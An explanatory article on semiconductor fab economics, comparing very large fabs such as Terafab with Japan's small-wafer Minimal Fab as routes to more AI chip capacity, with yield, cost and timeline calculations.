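# Small modular fabs and alternative fab designs as routes to faster chip capacity

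## How a chip factory works and what faster capacity means

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon or another semiconductor. The processors behind advanced AI come from a small number of very large fabs. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) runs most of them and makes chips to the designs of customers such as Nvidia and Apple. Such a fab costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to reach full output. Because demand for AI chips is well ahead of supply, these delays have renewed interest in the small modular fab, a short production line of standard units that a company could set up quickly and then copy. Other engineers would keep the large building and change the machines inside it. To judge whether either approach could bring more AI chips sooner, we need to know how a wafer is processed and be clear about what "sooner" means.

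### The process loop

Advanced fabs build chips in layers on wafers 300 mm across, and nearly every layer goes through the same steps. One machine deposits a thin film of insulator, metal or silicon, and another coats it with resist, a material that reacts to light. In lithography, a scanner prints the circuit pattern by projecting the image of a photomask, the master plate for that layer, onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film under the gaps. In the early layers, which hold the transistors, the fab also dopes and anneals the silicon. SFA Oxford, a consultancy, defines doping as adding particular atoms to change how silicon conducts, and annealing as the heat treatment that repairs the crystal and activates those atoms. Later layers are mostly wiring. The fab cleans and measures the wafer repeatedly between steps, because a speck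 of dust or a slightly thick film can spoil everything built on top of it.

Compendium's *Semiconductor Processing*, an anonymous set of technical notes, puts the full sequence at 500 to 1,500 steps, and a leading-edge AI processor is presumably in the upper part of that range. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses 13.5 nm light. The Dutch company ASML is the established supplier of the machines. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, TSMC's first "3 nm" process (the name of a generation, not a measurement of the chip) had about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number in its 5 nm process. Older scanners print the coarser layers, which probably bring the total to 80 or so. At that count, each patterned layer takes a dozen or more steps on average.

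Small losses add up over a long sequence of steps. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 37% of the chips would survive. Each pattern also has to line up with the ones below it. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* explains that contacts on modern processes have a very small landing area, so a slight misalignment can short a contact to the transistor's gate or slow the circuit down. TSMC added an insulating cap over the gate at 3 nm to guard against this. Anyone with a new lithography machine faces the same problem, since lining up dozens of fine patterns is much harder than printing one. A wafer's cycle time, the time it takes to pass through all its steps, runs to months at the leading edge, and much of that time is spent waiting.

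### Large dies, memory and packaging

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the huge number of multiplications and additions in an AI model. The arithmetic is simple, but supplying the data is harder. In Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 2023 interview, Jon Y, who makes videos about the chip industry, explains that moving data takes time and power even within a chip, and much more once the data leaves it. Designers therefore put as much as they can on one die, the piece of a wafer that becomes a single chip. The scanner can expose at most about 26 by 33 mm at once, which is called the reticle limit, so a conventional die cannot exceed roughly 8.6 cm².

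Large dies are hard to make for a simple statistical reason. Suppose fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average density of D per cm². A die of area A then catches A × D of them on average, and the probability that it catches none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, the share of dies that work. At 0.1 defects per cm², a die of 8 cm² yields about 45% and a die of 0.5 cm² about 95%. Compendium puts the usable area of a 300 mm wafer at about 700 cm². That is room for at most 87 of the large dies, of which some 39 would work, or for 1,400 of the small ones, of which about 1,330 would. (Fewer fit in practice, because rectangles waste space at the edge of a disc.) The same wafer gives less than half as much working silicon when the dies are large.

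The gap widens quickly as defects increase. At 0.2 defects per cm², the large die's yield falls to 20% while the small one's is still 90%, and at 0.5 the yields are 2% and 78%. A new fab nearly always starts with more defects than it ends with, so AI processors are about the worst product to start with. Real yields tend to be somewhat better than the formula predicts, because defects cluster and designers include spare circuits to replace dead ones. I don't expect that to change which chips are harder to make.

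Designers can recover some of the loss by splitting a processor into smaller dies and joining them in one package. Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Scaling Chips To 2nm And Below* reports that nearly all leading-edge chips now combine several dies, some from older processes. The connections between dies have to be dense. Intel's Foveros packaging uses bumps 25 or 35 microns apart, and its successor bonds the dies directly, with connections 9 microns apart. A modest fab could in principle supply the dies made with older processes without making the most advanced one.

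The processor has to fetch a model's parameters from memory chips, which memory makers produce separately on their own processes. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which the maker stacks memory dies on a base die and wires them together vertically. Advanced packaging places these stacks right next to the processor dies. The packages have become very big. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese-language account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports that the company now produces packages with five times the area of the reticle limit and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area.

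More wafers therefore do not automatically mean more accelerators. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. Three months earlier, on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst said that customers still named wafers as their biggest constraint. Both can be true of different customers, but a new source of wafers helps only as far as packaging and memory keep up.

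### From bare ground to full output

According to Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs, told an industry symposium in early 2025 that a large new fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the facility itself. The cleanroom can cover 40,000 m² and hold 2,000 process tools, each with about 50 connections for utilities such as power, gases and water. Such a project takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permits and design until wafer production can start. Blaschitz described one very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months.

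Much of that difference has little to do with the design of the fab. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* uses the same Exyte figures and attributes the difference to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. Blaschitz also cited experience, saying that Taiwanese builders do this work every day and can work from much less detailed drawings. Building a small fab in 18 months would therefore be fast for Arizona but normal for Taiwan.

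The recent sources on individual stages are weaker. *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis* comes from SupplyICs, a parts vendor, and *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning* comes from iFactory, which sells factory software. They differ most on tool installation.

| Stage | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 14–20 months in the US, 6–13 in Taiwan | Tom's Hardware |
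| Shell of the building | 12–18 months | SupplyICs |
| Cleanroom and its services | 9–12 months | SupplyICs |
| Tool installation and process qualification | 12–15 months, or 6–12 | SupplyICs; iFactory |
| Ramp to planned output and yield | 6–12 months, or 12–24 | SupplyICs; TSMC |

Skilled labour constrains fab construction more than capital or technology does, according to Joycelyn Yue of the construction company Skanska, writing for the trade association SEMI. Yue says a large project can have around 10,000 workers on site each day. Among other remedies, Yue suggests making parts of the plant off site, which is a step toward modular building.

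Installation means bringing in the tools, connecting them and getting each one to work individually. A single tool can cost from $10–20 million to $400 million, according to ABM's *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness*. Engineers then qualify the process by running test wafers through the entire sequence and adjusting it until the chips work reliably. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that each customer must also qualify its own designs on the new line. During the ramp that follows, the fab raises output and yield to the planned level.

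TSMC's own dates are a useful check on the vendors. In April 2026, Wei's rule of thumb was two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to ramp it up, which fits the sum of the later stages in the table fairly well. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* records that TSMC celebrated the arrival of the first tools at its first Arizona fab in December 2022 and began volume production in late 2024. That took about two years, starting from a building that was ready for machines. The second fab should go faster. TSMC finished the building in 2025, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, put the arrival of tools in the fourth quarter of 2026. By October, TSMC had moved volume production up to the third quarter of 2027. If the plan holds, tools to output will take under a year, with a process TSMC has run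 in Taiwan since 2022 and a workforce that has already brought one fab into production. The third fab shows how long the earlier stages take. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported that construction began in spring 2025, and Chen gives September 2027 for the first tools, well over two years later.

Developing a new process generation takes even longer. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that development, construction and ramp together now take five to seven years for a technology such as A14, TSMC's successor to its 2 nm process. A small building does not shorten development.

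### Three meanings of "faster"

The time to the first working wafer is the easiest thing to shorten and to announce. A first wafer requires one tool of each necessary kind and a process that works at least once. Rapidus, a Japanese company building a leading-edge fab in Hokkaido, had EUV running and a 2 nm prototype by July 2026. However, James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, noted that the company still had no committed volume customer.

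Buyers of AI chips care more about the time to a given monthly output. The industry measures this output in wafer starts per month, the number of new wafers a fab begins processing, and a gigafab typically handles 100,000 or more. That requires many copies of each tool, all producing the same results, and enough trained people to run them. Chipmakers can also add capacity without new buildings. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work in Taiwan, and any new kind of fab has to compete with such conversions as well.

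The growth rate of total output matters most over a decade. Headlines in SEMI's *Fab Related Articles* projected that world fab capacity would grow 6% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. At that pace, capacity doubles in ten to twelve years. Those figures cover all types of chips. Output from a new process can grow much faster because it starts from a small base. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that TSMC expects its 2 nm output to double in 2027.

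A design can produce its first wafer sooner and still fall behind in monthly capacity and total output, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one company finishes a small line of 500 wafer starts per month after 12 months, then adds another every month. A rival spends 48 months building a gigafab, which opens at 100,000 wafer starts per month. Wafer size and yield are the same for both. The small lines produce their first wafer three years earlier. By month 48 there are 37 of them, with a combined capacity of 18,500 wafer starts per month, and they have made about 333,000 wafers. The gigafab overtakes their running total in its fifth month.

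If the first company completes ten lines a month instead of one, it has 370 lines and 185,000 wafer starts per month by month 48, and the gigafab never catches up. The 12 months matter less than the rate of completion, which depends on how many tools, technicians and packaging slots the builder can obtain. If the small lines need the same scanners as the large fabs, each scanner they buy leaves one fewer for the large fabs, and total output may hardly rise. The gigafab's owner can also build several at once. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026.

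There are three main views on how to add capacity. Supporters of very large fabs argue that scale keeps advanced chips affordable and yields high, so the quickest way to get more AI chips is to build more gigafabs, faster. Supporters of very small fabs, of which Japan's Minimal Fab is the most developed example, argue that small standard tools and sealed wafer handling cut the cost and delay of a production line enough for many more organisations to build and copy one. Developers of new lithography machines argue that the printing step drives much of a fab's cost and complexity, and that a cheaper or finer way to print would change what a fab of any size can do.

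## The case for very large fabs

The owner of a leading-edge fab spends most of what the fab will cost before selling any chips. Tools, buildings and years of process development cost roughly the same whether the lines are full or half empty, so supporters of very large fabs want to spread that cost over as many wafers as possible. Some of the savings stop increasing at a modest size, while others continue to increase well beyond the size of the largest plant.

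### Tools that come only in whole numbers

A chipmaker cannot buy half a scanner. Take an EUV machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and spends 80% of the month on saleable wafers, with the rest going to maintenance, test wafers and waiting. A month has about 730 hours, which gives

200 × 0.8 × 730 = 116,800 exposures a month

A wafer with 20 EUV layers needs 20 exposures, so one scanner supports about 5,800 wafer starts per month. The assumed speed is close to ASML's ratings. ASML quoted 195 wafers an hour for its NXE:3800E at launch and 220 after an upgrade, and 175 for the EXE:5200B, which prints finer detail. At those speeds, a scanner supports between 5,100 and 6,400 wafer starts per month. The ratings are for a particular dose of light, and a layer that needs more light takes longer. The number of layers makes as much difference. With 25 layers, as in TSMC's first 3 nm process, a scanner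 running at the assumed speed supports only 4,700 wafer starts per month.

A smaller fab still has to buy a whole scanner. *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026) uses a price of about $400 million, the top of the range. The table spreads that price over five years of output. A cheaper scanner would lower every figure in the last column proportionally.

| Wafer starts per month | EUV scanners needed | Share of their capacity used | Scanner cost per wafer |
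|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 9% | $13,300 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 17% | $6,700 |
| 5,800 | 1 | 99% | $1,150 |
| 6,000 | 2 | 51% | $2,200 |
| 25,000 | 5 | 86% | $1,300 |
| 50,000 | 9 | 95% | $1,200 |
| 100,000 | 18 | 95% | $1,200 |

At 500 wafer starts per month, the scanner alone adds over $13,000 to the cost of each wafer. Nearly all of the saving from building a larger fab comes before 6,000 starts per month, however, and doubling a fab from 50,000 to 100,000 does not reduce the scanner cost per wafer.

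The same rounding applies to every other kind of tool, and the tools work at different speeds. Suppose the 2,000 tools in a large fab are of 200 kinds, and the fab needs 40 copies of the slowest kind (the 200 and the 40 are invented). A minimal line with one tool of each kind has a tenth as many tools but a fortieth of the output, because every wafer has to pass through the one slow tool. It needs four times as many tools per wafer, and most of them stand idle. A bigger fab can match the number of tools of each kind more closely to their speed. Rounding up wastes less than one tool of each kind, so the waste is under 10% for any kind the fab has at least ten of.

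### Spare tools

Tools break down and need regular servicing. A fab with one scanner that is available 80% of the time prints no EUV layers for about 146 hours a month. Wafers pile up in front of the scanner, and the tools after it have nothing to process. With nine scanners that fail independently, at least six are running 91% of the time, so a breakdown slows the fab instead of stopping it. Engineers can also stagger the servicing to make long stoppages even rarer.

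The owner of a small fab could buy a spare scanner, but at 5,800 wafer starts per month that would double the scanner cost to about $2,300 a wafer. For a fab with nine scanners, a spare raises the cost by a ninth. With one spare in each fab, the scanner cost per wafer is about $1,330 at 50,000 wafer starts per month and $1,270 at 100,000, so spares give the larger fab an advantage of about 5%.

### Shared plant and shared development

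Every fab needs ultrapure water, dozens of gases and chemicals, exhaust treatment and a very steady power supply. One large plant for each of these usually costs less per wafer than several small ones, and it needs fewer operators. But the facility accounts for only $4–6 billion of the $20 billion or more that Blaschitz gave for a large new fab. If a small fab's facility cost 50% more per wafer, the total investment per wafer would rise by about 10 to 15%. The facility's small share of the investment also limits the savings from simplifying the building, as in Elon Musk's idea of sealing the wafers so that the hall around them doesn't have to be clean.

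The cost of process development is a far stronger argument for scale. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a new process and uses it for five years. At 100,000 wafer starts per month, the development cost is about $830 a wafer, and at 5,000 it is almost $17,000. Larger output also gives engineers more wafers to learn from, so they may raise the yield sooner.

These savings depend on the company's total output, though, rather than the size of each fab. A chipmaker with twenty fabs of 5,000 wafer starts per month could spread its development cost over as many wafers as one with a single gigafab. But it would have to make all twenty lines behave identically and help its customers qualify their designs on each one, which costs money at every site. A newcomer can also license a process that another company has already developed.

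Pooled demand also saves money at the company level. The economics blog Conversable Economist discusses *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a 2025 paper by Brian Albrecht, Geoffrey Manne, David Teece and Mario Zúñiga. They argue that foundries such as TSMC, which make chips to other firms' designs, keep their tools busier than a firm that makes only its own chips can. Phone makers and data centre operators don't all cut their orders at the same time. The foundry also spreads its research costs over all its customers, who get an advanced process without paying for a fab.

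### How big is big enough

The minimum efficient scale is the smallest plant size at which cost per unit stops falling appreciably. Economists usually estimate it either by adding up the engineering costs of plants of different sizes or by looking at which sizes firms actually build and keep running. George Stigler proposed the second method in the 1950s and called it the survivor technique.

Under the engineering approach, the scanner cost per wafer for EUV work rises steeply below 5,800 wafer starts per month. The rounding loss falls to about 14% at 25,000 wafer starts and about 5% at 50,000. Other tools will have their own thresholds, and a full model would need the speed and price of each, but a fab should get most of the savings on tools somewhere between 25,000 and 50,000. The threshold should be much lower for older processes that don't use EUV, since their most expensive tools cost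 far less.

Companies' plans fit this range. Rapidus is aiming for 25,000 wafer starts per month in Hokkaido, according to 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026). The consultancy IBS (International Business Strategies) used 50,000 in a 2023 estimate of what a 2 nm fab costs, and TSMC's gigafabs handle 100,000 or more. This fourfold spread in size suggests that cost per wafer is fairly flat across the range. Rapidus is weak evidence for the lower end because it has large government subsidies and no committed volume customer, so nobody yet knows whether a fab of that size can compete.

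IBS estimated the cost of a 2 nm fab at about $28 billion, or $560 million for every 1,000 wafer starts per month. Spread over five years at full output, that is roughly $9,300 a wafer before materials, wages or research. At 70% of capacity, it is $13,300. Keeping a fab full therefore matters more than enlarging it, at least above about 25,000 wafer starts per month. Location can also matter more than added size. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that building a new fab in the United States and running it for ten years costs about 30% more than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore.

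Economies of scale therefore put an EUV line with 500 wafer starts per month at a large disadvantage, but the disadvantage is much smaller for a line with 25,000. The gigafab's remaining advantages over a mid-sized fab come mostly from its owner's size, because a larger company has more customers, more engineers, and more wafers over which to spread the cost of each new process.

### Rock's law

Those owners have become few because each generation of fabs costs more than the last. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, is best known for observing that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He also passed on a less cheerful rule, which he credited to the Intel board member Arthur Rock. As Conversable Economist explains, Rock's law holds that the cost of building a fab doubles every four years. As a formula,

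C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/4)

where C₀ is the cost today and t the number of years from now. That is about 19% a year. Over eight years the cost of a fab would rise fourfold while the number of transistors on a chip rose sixteenfold. If the fab's output of chips stayed the same, its cost per transistor would still fall by three quarters. This is why chipmakers could live with Rock's law for so long, provided they could raise the money and sell the chips.

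Fab costs appear to have risen more slowly in recent years than Rock's law predicts. IBS estimated that a 2 nm fab would cost $28 billion, 40% more than the roughly $20 billion it estimated for a 3 nm fab with the same capacity. TSMC began producing the two generations about three years apart, and Rock's law would predict a 68% increase over that time. At the slower rate, the cost doubles in a little over six years. This comparison is also cleaner than most because it holds capacity constant. Fab costs have risen partly because companies build bigger fabs, and that part of the increase does not indicate whether the cost per wafer has changed.

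Even the slower rate severely limits competition. Albrecht and colleagues note that TSMC typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on new plant and equipment, and that its total investment, including research, often exceeds 40–60%. A company with a tenth of TSMC's sales would have to invest several times its revenue to keep pace. Most chip companies gave up trying and now only design chips. Supporters of scale think it is efficient for a few firms to build fabs and everyone else to rent capacity in them.

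### Terafab

The largest current bet on scale is Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, Elon Musk's car and rocket companies, which want their own fab instead of relying on outside suppliers. Carlson and Grush (2026), in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*, covered the announcement in March 2026. Musk said that suppliers were expanding too slowly: "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips". He wants enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, mostly in space, along with 100 to 200 gigawatts on Earth.

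EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026) reports that construction began in April 2026 at Tesla's campus in Austin, where Terafab is building a test line, and that volume production will be in Grimes County. The Grimes County plan, which the companies announced in August, starts with an investment of $16.8 billion and at least 3,000 jobs. The finished campus would have more than 100 million square feet (9.3 million m²) of manufacturing space, over 200 times the cleanroom area of a large fab, although much of the space will presumably be for other uses.

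Estimates of the whole project's cost have risen. Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, put it at $55 billion in June. In October, Musk told investors that it could exceed $100 billion in the long term, according to Prior (2026) in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker*. By November he had agreed that it could reach $1 trillion, Phillips (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Just Put a $1 Trillion Chip Bill on Tesla's Table*. Tesla and SpaceX have not settled which of them pays for what.

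Terafab has told Japanese equipment makers that it is aiming for a million wafers a month after 2032, the capacity of ten gigafabs. About 700,000 would be memory wafers and just over 300,000 would be logic wafers, used for processors. At IBS's rate, the logic capacity alone would cost $168 billion, so $100 billion looks too low for the full plan. If the first $16.8 billion all went into 2 nm logic, it would buy about 30,000 wafer starts per month, which is a respectable size for a fab but only 3% of the target.

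The wafer target is also too low to meet Musk's target for computing power. If all 87 large dies on a wafer worked, and each drew one kilowatt, 3.6 million logic wafers a year would supply chips for about 313 gigawatts. That would cover what he wants on Earth, but the terawatt he wants in space would take more than three times as many wafers, or chips that draw much more power.

#### One site for everything

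Terafab would bring more of chip production together than a normal gigafab does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, logic, memory, packaging and testing would share one campus, where today they are usually in separate factories. Tesla and SpaceX expect this to shorten the production cycle. The campus would also make its own photomasks, and 张 reports that the aim is to cut a round of chip design from between six and nine months to a few weeks. If it works, new wafers would not have to wait for another company's packaging or memory. But Terafab would have to become good at several businesses at once, each with specialists who have decades of experience.

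Terafab is paying to license 14A, Intel's most advanced manufacturing process, and Musk's team will build and run the plant. According to 史 (2026), in *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工*, Intel staff are also helping to choose equipment, and the partners are looking at new tool layouts that would let them build faster. The licence saves Terafab years of development, but 14A is unfinished. Intel expects trial production in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028 if all goes well, and Terafab would have to reach volume that same year.

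TSMC has talked to Terafab too. People involved told *The Information* that a licence was unlikely, because TSMC would want control of any joint project and Musk would probably refuse. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which TSMC would help build and maintain the plant and lease capacity there in return. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Musk denied the rumours in October and raised the idea of subletting cleanroom space.

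#### Progress to December 2026

The project grew from a few dozen people to almost 300 in the months before early December, with many of them recruited from TSMC and Intel. Gary Jiang, who ran Intel fabs in Arizona, leads Tesla's side. The team has reportedly begun ordering tools from ASML and other leading suppliers.

Musk hopes for a first test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production in Grimes County in the third quarter of 2028. He told investors that the second date had "big error bars", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). At its annual meeting on 3 December, Tesla kept to late 2028. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) notes that Tesla gave no full construction schedule or cost.

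ASML was due to deliver an EUV scanner to Austin before the end of 2026, but delivery has already moved to early 2027 because the test line isn't ready. Tesla has discussed having Intel make its AI chips in Intel's own fabs if Terafab falls further behind.

The 2028 date looks very hard to meet. Exyte's American average of 38 months, counted from the August announcement, would put the first production wafers in Grimes County in October 2029, before production ramps up. Musk's companies have built other factories unusually fast, and the record of about 20 months in Taiwan shows that a large fab can be built in about half the American time. But fast construction would not give Terafab a finished process or a workforce that has run one before.

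### Capital, delay and suppliers

Terafab also shows the weakest point in the case for scale, which is that a gigafab's owner commits tens of billions of dollars years before knowing what demand will be. Intel has erred in both directions, cancelling fabs in three countries and then running out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). Foundries reduce this risk by serving many customers, but Terafab plans to serve only Musk's companies. If sales of robots or orbital data centres disappoint, it will have few other buyers unless it leases space to TSMC or another company. Suppliers and analysts already question whether there will be enough demand, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*.

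An owner can limit the danger by building in phases. Terafab begins with a test line and a first phase that is a small part of the plan. But the owner of a large site still has to build the shell and utilities early, and a half-equipped fab costs more per wafer until the rest of the tools arrive.

Slow first output is expensive even when demand holds up. With capital at 8% a year, delaying a finished $28 billion fab by one year costs $2.2 billion, or about $3,700 for each wafer in a full year's production. That is about three times the table's scanner cost per wafer for a fab of this size. A smaller fab, if it did open a year earlier, could be considerably less efficient and still match the large fab's overall cost. In practice this advantage would be smaller, because an owner pays for most of the tools late in the project.

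More money does little to relieve the shortage of suppliers. Terafab has told ASML that it may want up to 100 EUV scanners between 2027 and 2030. That number is consistent with its monthly wafer target. The 300,000 logic wafers would need about 52 machines if each had 20 EUV layers, and the 700,000 memory wafers would need another 30 if each had five. But ASML sold only 48 EUV systems in 2025 (范, 2026, *馬斯克造晶片卡關 關鍵設備傳延到明年*). Buying 100 over four years would take about half of that output each year.

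ASML has left most of the request out of its production forecasts because people inside the company think the plan is too ambitious. This could delay Terafab. If ASML doesn't expand for the order, the machines may not be built by the time the buildings are ready, and Terafab could get them only by taking other chipmakers' places in the queue. A small fab that uses EUV would join the same queue, probably behind customers who order dozens of scanners at a time.

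## Japan's Minimal Fab and the case for very small fabs

Shiro Hara's group at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) designed the Minimal Fab in 2010 for customers whom gigafabs serve badly. Most chip designs sell in small numbers, and a company that needs a few hundred sensors cannot fill a production run at a large foundry. The Minimal Fab is a set of small standard tools that process one half-inch wafer at a time without a cleanroom. It has no EUV scanner, so buyers do not have to wait for one from ASML. The group began developing the tools in 2011, and about 140 Japanese companies and organisations later joined the work.

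### Why a thousandth of the size

In a November 2018 lecture, Hara argued that mass production would go to China and developing countries, leaving rich countries to make valuable products in small numbers. Small-volume manufacturing is rarely profitable, however, and Hara blamed the size of the factories. A large fab needs a huge investment. Hara estimated that its tools do useful work only 10–50% of the time and that 90% of design spending goes on checking and correcting. An inventor who has made a device on a small laboratory sample also has to develop it again on production machines, and many inventions never get that far.

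The estimate of 10–50% can't apply to every large fab, because TSMC could hardly earn what it does if its tools stood idle most of the time. The estimate is more plausible for a fab that keeps switching between small orders, which is the kind of work Hara has in mind.

Hara based the size of the Minimal Fab on the number of different products in progress at a typical chip factory on any day, which is about 1,000. Ideally a customer would have a factory that worked on one product a day, so Hara proposed a factory a thousandth as big. The investment would fall from 500 billion yen to 500 million, and the plant would shrink from 200 m across to 10 m. A half-inch wafer has 1/576 of the area of a 300 mm wafer, which is roughly in line with the thousandfold reduction.

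The intended pace is one minute per process step. A line that runs day and night would then finish

60 × 24 × 30 = 43,200 wafers a month

With one chip on each wafer, the Minimal Fab could make 100,000 chips, the total lifetime sales of a modest product, in a little over two months. In a seminar in Moscow covered by the journal Nanoindustry, Hara estimated that a modern large fab needs a batch of about 100,000 chips to be worthwhile, while the Minimal Fab could work with 100.

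### Tools of one size

*Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) describes process tools that all have the same case. The case is 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high, about the size of a narrow locker. A complete line needs twenty-odd tools, according to Asahi Kasei's *ARC Watching* (2023). Suppliers sell more than 30 models and are developing about 20 more. Each tool needs electricity, compressed air, nitrogen and an exhaust pipe. The chemicals fit inside the case because cleaning a wafer takes only about 10 ml.

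A Minimal Fab wafer is 12.5 mm across and 0.25 mm thick. Resist doesn't coat the rim evenly, which leaves about 1 cm² for circuits. A person or a small conveyor carries the wafer between tools in a sealed container, so the room around them can be an ordinary office. The tools share one user interface and one control system. Hara's *Cyber Physical System in Minimal Fab for Semiconductor Devices* describes common factory software that already runs the whole line.

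The exposure tool uses a digital micromirror device instead of a photomask. The device is a chip covered with tiny tilting mirrors, like the one in some projectors. A design file controls whether each mirror sends light to the wafer or elsewhere. In *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*, Yokogawa, an industrial automation company, promises finished devices within days. The company sells complete lines and was the first operator that the Minimal Fab Promotion Organization certified.

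### One wafer through the line

The current process makes CMOS circuits, the standard form of digital logic, which pair n-type and p-type transistors. *13.4 Si系プロセス・Si系薄膜・MEMS・装置技術* (2024), a set of abstracts from the Japan Society of Applied Physics, gives many of the details. The wafer has a layer of silicon only 100 nm thick on top of an insulator.

A cleaning tool first holds a small pool of chemical on the wafer, which is so small that surface tension alone keeps the liquid in place. The tool then rinses the wafer and spins it dry at 3,000 revolutions a minute in nitrogen. Next, a coater spreads a liquid that contains boron, and a furnace drives the boron into the silicon. An oxidation furnace then turns some of the silicon into oxide. The longer the oxidation runs, the thinner the remaining silicon and the lower the voltage that switches on an n-type transistor, so engineers can tune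 that voltage by changing the oxidation time. A second round of doping, with phosphorus, forms the two ends of the transistor.

Lithography takes three tools: a coater that spins on about a micron of resist, the mirror tool and a developer. An etcher then cuts through the thin silicon to leave a separate island for each transistor, and another tool strips the remaining resist with acid. A furnace grows the thin oxide under the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor. A sputtering tool, which knocks atoms off a metal target and onto the wafer, deposits titanium nitride, and lithography and etching shape it into the gate. The line deposits and patterns aluminium wiring in the same way, once for each layer. Other minimal tools test and package the chip.

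Hara's group timed a simpler version at the SEMICON Japan trade fair in 2013, making seven wafers of transistors in 30 steps. Each wafer took 10 hours and 25 minutes on average, with 60% of that time spent in processing, 38% waiting and 2% moving between tools. Hara estimated that an ordinary prototype line would take a month, with processing accounting for about 1% of the time.

That is an impressive result for prototyping, but it is much slower than one minute per step. Sixty percent of 10 hours and 25 minutes is 375 minutes, or an average of 12.5 minutes for each of the 30 steps. A line with one tool per step can't run faster than its slowest tool, so it would finish at most 3,500 wafers a month, about a twelfth of the target. Adding copies of the slow tools would raise both the output and the price of the line.

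Later figures don't show the gap closing. The group's new ion implanter, which shoots dopant atoms into the silicon, takes 2 to 10 minutes per dose. In Moscow, Hara gave a figure of about 30 steps a day, compared with two for a batch in a conventional fab. The announcement of a December 2024 seminar on the Minimal Fab described 20 a day as normal. Hara's figure for conventional fabs looks too low for a leading-edge line, since a 1,000-step process would take 500 days at that pace.

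### What a line costs

SemiMedia (2020) reported a starting price of $5.8 million, and Yokogawa quotes a few hundred million to several billion yen. The most specific price is in a recent listing for a Japanese energy-saving subsidy, where the Promotion Organization prices a system at 1.2 billion yen (about $8 million at 150 yen to the dollar), plus 20 million yen a year for upkeep. If that buys 20 to 30 tools, the average tool costs 40–60 million yen (about $270,000 to $400,000). The listed price is more than twice the 500 million yen given in Hara's 2018 lecture, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of a gigafab.

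The cost of each chip depends on how many wafers go through the line. The listed price and upkeep, spread over five years, come to 260 million yen a year. The table divides that by three rates of output, leaving out wages and materials.

| How the line runs | Wafers a year | Equipment cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| One wafer a minute, as Hara intended | 518,000 | 500 yen ($3) |
| 12.5 minutes a step, as in 2013 | 41,500 | 6,300 yen ($42) |
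| One wafer at a time from start to finish, 40 hours each | 216 | 1.2 million yen ($8,000) |

The 40 hours come from an experiment in the JSAP abstracts. For comparison, TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Wafer* reported that TSMC planned to charge about $20,000 in 2025 for a 300 mm wafer from its 4 nm class of processes. That is around $29 per usable cm². On a Minimal Fab line running at its 2013 speed, equipment alone would cost more than that per cm², and the circuits would be far coarser.

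Hara's argument can still hold for very small orders. A laboratory that needs ten sensors next week doesn't care about the price per cm², and no foundry will sell it so few. But the line costs little mostly because it produces little, and anyone who needs a large amount of silicon would pay more per cm² than at a conventional fab.

### What the lines have made

The group made its first device, a cantilever (a tiny silicon beam), in 2012, but needed some conventional tools to do it. In 2013 it made p-type transistors entirely on minimal tools. By 2015 it had made CMOS transistors and a ring oscillator, a loop of switches that flips back and forth continuously and is a common first test of a logic process. A packaged chip followed in 2016.

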